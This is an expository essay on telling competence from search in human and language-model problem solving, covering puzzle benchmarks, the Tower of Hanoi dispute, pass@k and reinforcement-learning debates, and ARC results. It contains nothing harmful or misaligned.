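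Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) kept the puzzle's structure but varied how easily people could see it. Each solver got a blank grid, a coloured board, a board with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, or one with "bread" and "butter" instead. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank grid, and needed about one hint on average instead of three. Results for the other two boards fell in between. "Bread" and "butter" probably helped most because solvers don't expect those words on a chessboard, while they are used to seeing colours there and have no reason to think the colours matter.

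Solvers typically began by trying to cover the board. One graduate student in chemical engineering kept trying for 18 hours and filled 61 pages with notes without finding the answer. Others gave up on laying dominoes after repeated failures and looked for a different way to describe the problem. It helped them to notice that the squares left over after each failure always had the same colour. Kaplan and Simon conclude that insight is a kind of search through descriptions of the problem instead of through arrangements of dominoes. Cues on the board and a habit of looking for things that never change keep that search short. *What makes an insight problem?* treats their work as an exception, since theories that explain problem solving as search had otherwise made little progress in explaining insight.

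People can still need to search after finding the right description of a problem. In a puzzle by the psychologist George Katona, 16 matches form five squares, and moving three matches has to leave four squares of the same size. Four squares have 16 sides in total, so each match must end up as a side of only one square. *Insight and Search in Katona’s Five-Square Problem* tested 168 people on this puzzle. A hint that narrowed the search and a hint about how to see the problem each had little effect alone, but people who received both solved the puzzle clearly more often.

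### Brainteasers solved by brute force

Language models write out their solutions, so a tester can look at the method as well as the answer. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) took the 250 hardest mathematics and 250 hardest logic puzzles from Braingle, a website for brainteasers. Students from a university mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. Every puzzle comes with a human solution, and many can be solved either by a long search or by a short argument.

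Han and colleagues call a solution brute force if it works through the possibilities until one fits. Typical signs are computer code, guessing and checking, and calculations that no person could do by hand. A creative solution reframes the problem or uses a shortcut that avoids most of the work. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sorted all the solutions, including its own, after seeing labelled examples. For each model, Han and colleagues checked 20 of o3's judgments about whether an answer was correct, and agreed with all of them. Its judgments about whether a solution is brute force deserve less trust, because that is more a matter of opinion.

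One of the puzzles shows the difference well. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. The first two conditions imply that Sue's amount is 7/5 of Sandy's. With an ordinary prompt, o3 derived this ratio and then checked all the possible values.

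When the prompt ruled out brute force, o3 turned the digit condition into algebra. If Sue's amount has six digits, with d as the first and the rest forming the number R, she has 100,000d + R and Sandy has 10R + d. The ratio then gives 65R = 499,993d. Since 499,993 is 13 × 38,461, this simplifies to 5R = 38,461d, so d must be 5 and R must be 38,461. Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. The same model could solve the puzzle either way, and the prompt determined which method it used.

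The table gives the results for all seven models as percentages, with mathematics first and logic second. The first three models are small ones trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. In the fourth column, the prompt included a hint and a warning that brute force would get no credit.

| Model | Correct answers | Brute force where the human solution had none | The same, with threat and hint | Adequate summaries of the human solution |
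|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 17.2 / 4.0 | 26.8 / 18.0 | 26.4 / 20.0 | 26.0 / 4.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 41.2 / 22.0 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 27.6 / 32.0 | 65.2 / 40.0 |
| Llama 70B | 42.4 / 24.4 | 24.4 / 23.2 | 24.0 / 19.6 | 67.6 / 44.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0 / 37.8 | 31.2 / 32.4 | 25.2 / 26.0 | 84.0 / 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8 / 44.6 | 14.0 / 13.7 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 86.0 / 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 / 49.2 | 16.9 / 15.7 | 10.0 / 13.0 | 79.3 / 70.9 |
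| o3 | 79.6 / 68.4 | 9.5 / 15.9 | 3.7 / 5.1 | 82.9 / 77.6 |

The third column makes the models look worse than people, but it leaves out the puzzles where only the human solution used brute force. On the mathematics puzzles that o3 answered with an ordinary prompt, 13% of its solutions and 11% of the human ones used brute force. With the threat alone, its rate fell to about 6%, below the human rate of 10% on the puzzles it answered under that prompt. On logic puzzles with an ordinary prompt, its rate was 18%, against 9% for people. A hint alone brought it close to the human rate, and the threat and hint together brought it below that rate. The rate also varied widely by type of puzzle. With an ordinary prompt, o3 used brute force on 36% of puzzles about finding a number with special properties, but on less than 4% of algebra puzzles.

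Both the human solutions and o3's answers in this comparison may leave out some searching. People rarely include their failed attempts when they post a solution online, and OpenAI doesn't publish the reasoning o3 does before it answers. A short, clever argument may have followed a long search, as it did for the people with the dominoes.

Han and colleagues also asked whether models fall back on brute force because they can't understand the better solution. They gave each model the human solution to summarise and had o3 judge the summary. They report that models used brute force more often on puzzles where their summary was inadequate, but their figures support this only in part. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek R1 used brute force on 20% of the mathematics puzzles whether or not it could summarise the solution. A gap appeared only when the prompt discouraged brute force or contained a hint.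 With both, R1 used brute force on 13% of the puzzles it could summarise and 26% of those it could not, though there were only about 35 of the latter. On logic puzzles there was no consistent pattern. Since R1 sometimes used brute force even on puzzles whose solutions it could summarise, a model can evidently follow a short argument that it didn't find, as people often do.

A model can also summarize an argument well without being able to tell whether it is right. In another test, Han and colleagues presented o3's wrong solutions as correct and the human solutions as the model's own mistakes. The models usually accepted this and described supposed errors in the correct solution. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 5 from two 2s, and the human answer is the square root of .2 to the power of −2. DeepSeek V3 objected that ".2" contains an implied zero.

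Changing only the surface of the problems had a small effect. Han and colleagues rewrote 30 of the hardest stories as competition problems with the same mathematics. All three models they tested solved slightly more of the problems in this form, but most individual results stayed the same.

These findings bear on half of a claim by Moore. According to the summary printed above his essay, AI can reach a correct answer by brute force, but only humans experience the leap from confusion to clarity that replaces mechanical search with an elegant path. Puzzle scores cannot show whether a model experiences anything. It is easier to check whether a model produces the elegant path, and in 2025 the better models often did. They also sometimes searched when a short argument was available. Changing the prompt could reduce this, so searching did not always mean that the model was unable to find the argument.

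### When the old method stops working

Braingle's puzzles are public, so a model may have seen some of the clever solutions in training. A stricter test first makes sure that a model has learned one method, then sets a problem that needs another. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built such pairs from templates. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the possible numbers of each letter gives six cases and 130 words. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. For n = 10, the old method requires 63 cases. But the only words that can't be made are those that use the same letter n times, so the answer is 3^n − 3, or 59,046 for n = 10.

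In another pair, the old method fails. A solver can solve the training equations by listing every fraction that could be a solution and trying each one. The test equation is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x = 4. For this equation, the list contains only 1, 2, 4 and their negatives, and none of them works. Writing x as t − 2/t turns the left side into t⁵ − 32/t⁵. The equation is then quadratic in t⁵, with solutions 8 and −4, and x is about 0.196.

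Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding correct answers to 1,000 problems of the familiar kind. Its accuracy on those problems improved greatly, rising by 56 percentage points on matrix rank, for example. On problems that needed a new idea, its accuracy usually stayed close to zero. The only notable gain there was ten points, and the model's written reasoning showed that it was still using the naive method, on variants simple enough for that method to work. On unfamiliar matrix-rank problems, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% because training had made the old method more dominant. The result applies to two small models and one training method, since Sun and colleagues did not run this test on the leading models of the time.

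Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested larger models by rewriting 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a widely used collection of American competition problems. Each problem got two new versions with wording close to the original. The simple version can be solved by the same method, while the hard one can't. The answers changed in both, so reciting the old answer never helped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models:

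| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath is the clearest case of memorised answers. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5% from its test set. After a simple change to the numbers, it solved 7% and 8% respectively. The stronger models' scores fell little or not at all after simple changes, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised answers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) summarises the research on altered problems as showing that language models only match complex patterns, but a pattern that still gives correct answers with new numbers may already be a usable method.

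The last column is harder to interpret because the hard versions are also harder in themselves, so even a person who understood everything would probably lose some points. The wrong answers are better evidence than the scores. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting next to each other. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be consecutive, but now the middle one has to speak second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

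In 20 further attempts at this problem, the model was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to an old method or assumption that no longer applied. The samples are small, and the researchers had to judge each case themselves. But they found the same effect on a larger scale when they put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. Large commercial models solved some hard versions they had previously failed but failed others they had previously solved, with little net improvement. The old solution gave the models useful mathematics but also misled them about which problem they were solving.

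All of these scores come from models released by the spring of 2025, which their makers have since replaced. The scores are out of date as measures of what language models can do, but they are still useful examples of how changing a problem can reveal the method used to solve it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Making a problem larger keeps the method the same, which seems to make it the cleanest of these tests, but a dispute in June 2025 showed how much else can change with size. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The structure is simple. To move n discs, the solver moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest,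 and then moves the others on top of it. But this takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list all of them.

The models did well with few discs and failed completely from about ten. Near that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the procedure in the prompt did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably carry out exact procedures.

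Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had measured how much the models could write. For 15 discs, the full list has 32,767 moves. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one. Lawsen wrote the reply with the help of an AI model, and later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes. His argument about length works only for towers of about 13 discs or more. If a move takes about ten tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), ten discs need some 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000.

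A small error rate could explain more of the drop in scores. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with a probability of 99.9%, and one wrong move spoils the whole solution. It would then solve 88% of towers with seven discs, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. The score would fall steeply even though the model followed the procedure equally well at every size. Lawsen was also right about another puzzle in the set, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. With six or more pairs, this puzzle has no solution, like the damaged chessboard, but the test counted models as failing when they didn't find one.

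Models may also stop following a procedure before they run out of space. Sun and colleagues looked at DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, which Gaussian elimination finds step by step. In these answers, calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning on the smallest matrices but less than 40% on the largest, where guesses about the answer took up more of the text. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate on the large matrices than on the small ones, so arithmetic slips were not the main problem.

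### What failure and success can show

The psychologist Chaz Firestone offers a way to sort out such cases in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the knowledge or capacity behind it. A system can fail because it lacks the competence or because the test keeps the competence from showing. In one of Firestone's examples, which are mostly about vision, image-recognition networks confidently name objects in some images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the networks see nothing like what people see, because the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say "noise". When experimenters gave people labels to choose from, they often picked the network's label.

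Firestone concludes that a fair comparison has to put the same limits on people and machines, or remove them from both. Few people would write out the 1,023 moves for a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and nobody would infer that they don't understand the puzzle. To show that a system doesn't understand a problem's structure, a tester should therefore first establish that it can do the individual steps and has enough room for the answer, and then check that it still fails when the form of the answer changes. If a model can write a program that prints the moves, that is some evidence that it understands the Tower of Hanoi, but weak evidence, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses and the model may have memorised the program. A better test would change the rules, for example by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, and ask for a new program.

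The mistake on the round-table problem is more informative than the failures with ten discs, because the problem is short, the arithmetic is easy, and 1/12 is the correct answer to the old question. This suggests the model reused a method without checking whether it still fitted. But the model also got the problem right in half of the attempts, so it had the knowledge but couldn't use it reliably. A score from a single attempt would have hidden this, whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

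Success on a changed problem also doesn't show whether the solver used search or structure, because a searcher can search again, as the labelling procedure does for Wythoff's game. Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a short brute-force program solved many of their problems, including ones they had changed so that the old method would fail. The model in Sun and colleagues' experiment gained its ten points in the same way. The model o3 worked out how much money Sandy and Sue had by checking values, which gives the same answer as the algebra.

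Such a test can separate the two methods only if the change makes searching hard but leaves the structure easy to use. Huang's team did this in some problems by replacing key numbers with much larger ones. The chessboard can be enlarged in the same way. If a board has a thousand squares on each side and lacks two opposite corners, one colour is still two squares short and the argument is no longer than before, but searching through the possible domino placements is infeasible. If a problem can't be enlarged this way, the tester has to limit how much the solver can search.

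## Experiments that change the amount of search

The simplest way to change how much a language model searches is to change the number of attempts it gets. Models pick their words partly at random, so a model can write a different solution to the same problem each time. If each attempt is right with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts, 63% with a hundred and 99.996% with a thousand.

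*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary score. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its pass@k is 50% for every k. Another model that solves each problem half of the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

In practice, p is unknown, so researchers draw more than k samples, count the correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one. If two of ten samples are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible choices contain no correct answer, and the estimate is 64/120, or 53%. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula instead gives 49%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

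A high pass@k doesn't require much competence. The player who picks random moves from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 is right one time in twelve, so fifty attempts have about a 99% chance of including the winning move. But he can't tell which of the fifty it is. If he uses a table of solved positions to find it, all of the competence at Nim is in the table.

### Thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts can improve a weak model's results. The title refers to the idea that monkeys hitting keys at random would eventually type any given text.

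| Model | Test | Attempts | Solved with one attempt | Solved with all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| Gemma 2B | Programming contests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| Pythia, all sizes | Programming contests | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the software faults in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, overtaking the best system of the time, which fixed 43% in one attempt. These models are long out of date, but the figures still show what search can and can't add. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The chances must therefore have been very uneven, with many faults at or near zero. The Pythia models had so little competence at programming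 that they gained nothing from even 10,000 attempts.

Some of Pythia's success on MATH was probably luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. A program that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by accident.

The results also depend on how the answers are checked. When Brown and colleagues checked attempts against an answer key, Llama 3 8B solved 82.9% of the MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. When they instead chose the final answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score solutions, the best result was 40.5% with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, the model had nearly always written a correct answer, but both methods often failed to select it. This is less of a problem for programs and formal proofs because a computer can check them automatically.

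### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of search for training. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a verifier checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 rely on this method. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR gives models new abilities or makes better use of the ones they have, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

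They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models, called base models, overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

Two invented problems show how this can happen. Suppose training raises the chance of solving the first from 10% to 90% and lowers the chance of solving the second from 2% to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%, because 256 attempts were almost always enough to solve both problems before training and are enough for only the first afterward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the decline to problems like the second, where correct solutions exist but are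 rare. At a 2% success rate, eight training attempts all fail 85% of the time, and the model may settle on a wrong approach before it generates a right one.

Because lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. The base model occasionally solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school competition, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found that the base model was quite likely to generate the trained model's solutions itself, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised scores at every k.

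On this interpretation, RLVR moves the search from use to training, much as someone who keeps the program found by Levin's universal search doesn't need to search for it again. The model alone becomes more competent, but the model combined with repeated attempts and a verifier becomes slightly less competent.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers with bad reasoning. They counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, as judged by a smaller DeepSeek model. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the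 base model's training data ended. But there was little difference on two easier tests and no improvement on Minerva. The judge can also make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

They also explain how a verifier that checks only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 20% of the time. The average success rate is then 27%. Training makes solutions that do better than average more likely, so correct reasoning becomes more common. The argument fails if a flawed method produces right answers more often than correct reasoning does.

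Wen and colleagues report another reply, that the training in these comparisons was too short or too narrow for new methods to emerge. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that more of the same training can make the problem worse. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, their model's average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain that, if attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's solutions less varied.

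Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Such training has no successes to reinforce, so it can only make the failed solutions less likely. Even ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost a larger number that the base model had solved. The gains don't prove that the ability was new, because the base model may already have had a small chance of solving those problems. With a success rate of one in a thousand, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

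Earlier training also affects what reinforcement learning improves. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved mainly pass@1 in models already trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but it also improved pass@32 in models without that training.

The researchers also disagree about what would count as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on school problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. *RL Excursions* would call this an expansion, because pass@k rose at a large k. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the base model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts.

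*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows why pass@k can't settle questions of competence when k is very large. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, however small. The paper proposes reporting how many problems a model solves at least a given fraction of the time, which is closer to competence as a stable ability. By that standard, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts isn't competent at it, but a system that can make all 256 attempts and check them may be.

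### Grid puzzles and the price of an answer

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it has met before. Skill is only the product of this process, and a system can also get it from a great deal of preparation. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately, so his definition is mainly about how much a system can do with little experience.

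To test this ability, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. With ten colours, there are 10^100 ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid, so guessing the answer is hopeless.

Searching for the rule is more promising. Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public contest in 2020 with a program that did this. He wrote grid operations by hand, such as cropping, mirroring or picking out an object, and the program tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Such a search soon needs a lot of computation, since even a hundred operations can form a million chains of three. Wind also supplied much of the structure himself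 by choosing operations that suit this kind of puzzle.

The best entry in the 2024 contest, a language model with extra training on each puzzle, reached about 54%. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different set of hidden puzzles, and 88% with more computation. For the lower score, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $20 per puzzle according to Chollet's announcement. For the higher score, it made 1,024 attempts at each and used 172 times as much computation, which would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle at the same rate. The organisers later raised these estimates considerably. The extra search raised the score by twelve percentage points, but the lower score was already far above anything brute force had achieved.

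For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers dropped puzzles that simple program search could solve and combined more rules in a single puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best 2025 contest entry solved 24% of the private set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

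### Correct grids from unintended rules

A rule can fit a puzzle's examples without being the rule the designer intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and state the rule they used. ConceptARC is a set of 480 simple puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside, or same and different. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours, sorted their code numbers and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer.

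The models received the grids as numbers, with medium reasoning effort and the ability to run code. People saw pictures. Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns refer only to correct grids:

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
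| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a stated rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human share rises to 9% if we leave out the rules nobody could classify. People might also have used more shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of pictures. A model may not have used the rule it stated, though the stated rule agreed with its grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined.

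When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was correct about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule worked on every example but gave the wrong answer on the test.

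The study also varied how much o3 reasoned. Without code, raising the effort from low to medium increased its correct grids from 68% to 77%. But o3 stated the intended rule for about 54% of all puzzles at low effort and 55% at medium, while the share with an unintended rule that fitted the examples rose from about 21% to 28%. The examples act as a verifier here, and the longer search mostly found more unintended rules that satisfied it. The comparison rests on one run at each setting, and when the models repeated 48 puzzles three times, only about 55% of the rules received the same classification each time.

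A low score can also understate competence. When o3 received pictures, it produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often understood the rule but made a mistake drawing the grid. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may rely less on shortcuts.

### Games that count actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to learn by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting actions, because this works for both people and machines and because each action in an unfamiliar environment may carry a risk. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The score on each level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at one. A model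 that needs 100 actions where a person needs ten gets 1% of the credit, so trying everything scores badly. Reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score.

People could solve all 135 games, while the best language model at launch scored 0.37%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using a harness (the software that connects a model to a game) that people had written for that game. With the same kind of help, it scored zero on an unfamiliar game. The successful strategy had come from the people who wrote the harness.

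By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with two general settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. Chollet accepted such settings if they are available to all users and were not developed for the test.

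In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gave results for two harnesses on the same day. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows the score and the total cost for four of the six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
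|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two scores for Astra at the end of October. With the provider's harness, switching from maximum effort to none lowered the score by only two points and raised the cost by a third. Keeping what it had already worked out helped Astra more than extra reasoning at each step.

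With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, which The Decoder described as the standard at launch. Even so, ARC Prize was wrong to expect that people would still need fewer actions once machines could finish the games.

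Solving a game in few actions suggests that a player has understood how it works, but doesn't rule out search, because a player that has learned the rules can try out moves in its head. Astra did something similar in a separate test where it could run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs that modelled the rules and searched for a route. It used structure instead of exploring in the game, and then used search to plan.

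The games may also have become less novel to the models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than the predecessor when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. It's also unclear how novel the games were to Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader objection that tests like ARC may measure talent for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's result doesn't establish general intelligence, since the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

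### Is economy part of competence?

The best argument for counting economy as part of competence is that competence would otherwise be too easy to achieve. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text some chance will solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts. If economy didn't count, monkeys typing at random would be as competent as a mathematician, provided somebody checked their pages. Economy also separates systems with similar scores, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that ARC solvers of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

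One could object that a correct answer is no less correct for having taken a lot of computation. If many agents search for a theorem about the zeta function and one of them finds a proof, the failed attempts don't weaken it. On this view, efficiency is a measure of how much computation an answer takes, which helps us decide whether the answer is worth it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

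Prices are also a poor measure of ability. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, so Astra's 99.9% run covered at most 110 and cost at least $170 per game. But most of the human fee pays for a person's time. The energy a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity, so the human figure varies by a factor of about 19,000 depending on what is counted. A system that searches more can also cost less. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the software faults for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

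Both arguments are partly right, because one concerns the time and money spent on each attempt and the other concerns how quickly the amount of computation grows with the problem. A faster chip or a lower price makes each attempt quicker or cheaper without changing what the solver can do with a problem. But on ten heaps of a hundred objects, the labelling procedure needs so much more computation than Bouton's rule that no likely discount would close the gap. This difference in growth is a difference in competence, and we can't measure it from a single bill, whether $20 or $3,400.

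## Tests of whether a model's answers fit together

The Nim player who mixed Bouton's rule with the equal-heaps heuristic gave two answers that couldn't both be right. In tests of global coherence, testers look for such contradictions in an AI model by comparing its answers across a whole domain and checking whether a single account of the domain could produce them all. They can do this without limiting the model's search or examining the network's internals.

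### Four junctions on one street

As an example, suppose a street has four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Every ride starts at junction 1, and each move goes one junction east (E) or west (W). A model is trained on many rides, written as strings of E and W, without ever seeing the map, and then has to continue new ones.

The simplest test checks whether the model's next move is legal. But junctions 2 and 3 both allow E and W, so this test can't show whether the model tells them apart. The two junctions differ only over two moves, since EE is legal from junction 2 but runs off the end of the street from junction 3. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a more extreme example. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand squares high, until all the columns are full. A program that ignores the board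 and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, using two requirements based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The first, which they call compression, is that rides ending at the same junction, such as E and EEW, must allow the same continuations. A model that meets this requirement can replace all the rides to a junction with the junction itself, hence the name. The second, distinction, is that rides ending at different junctions, such as E and EE, must differ in at least one continuation.

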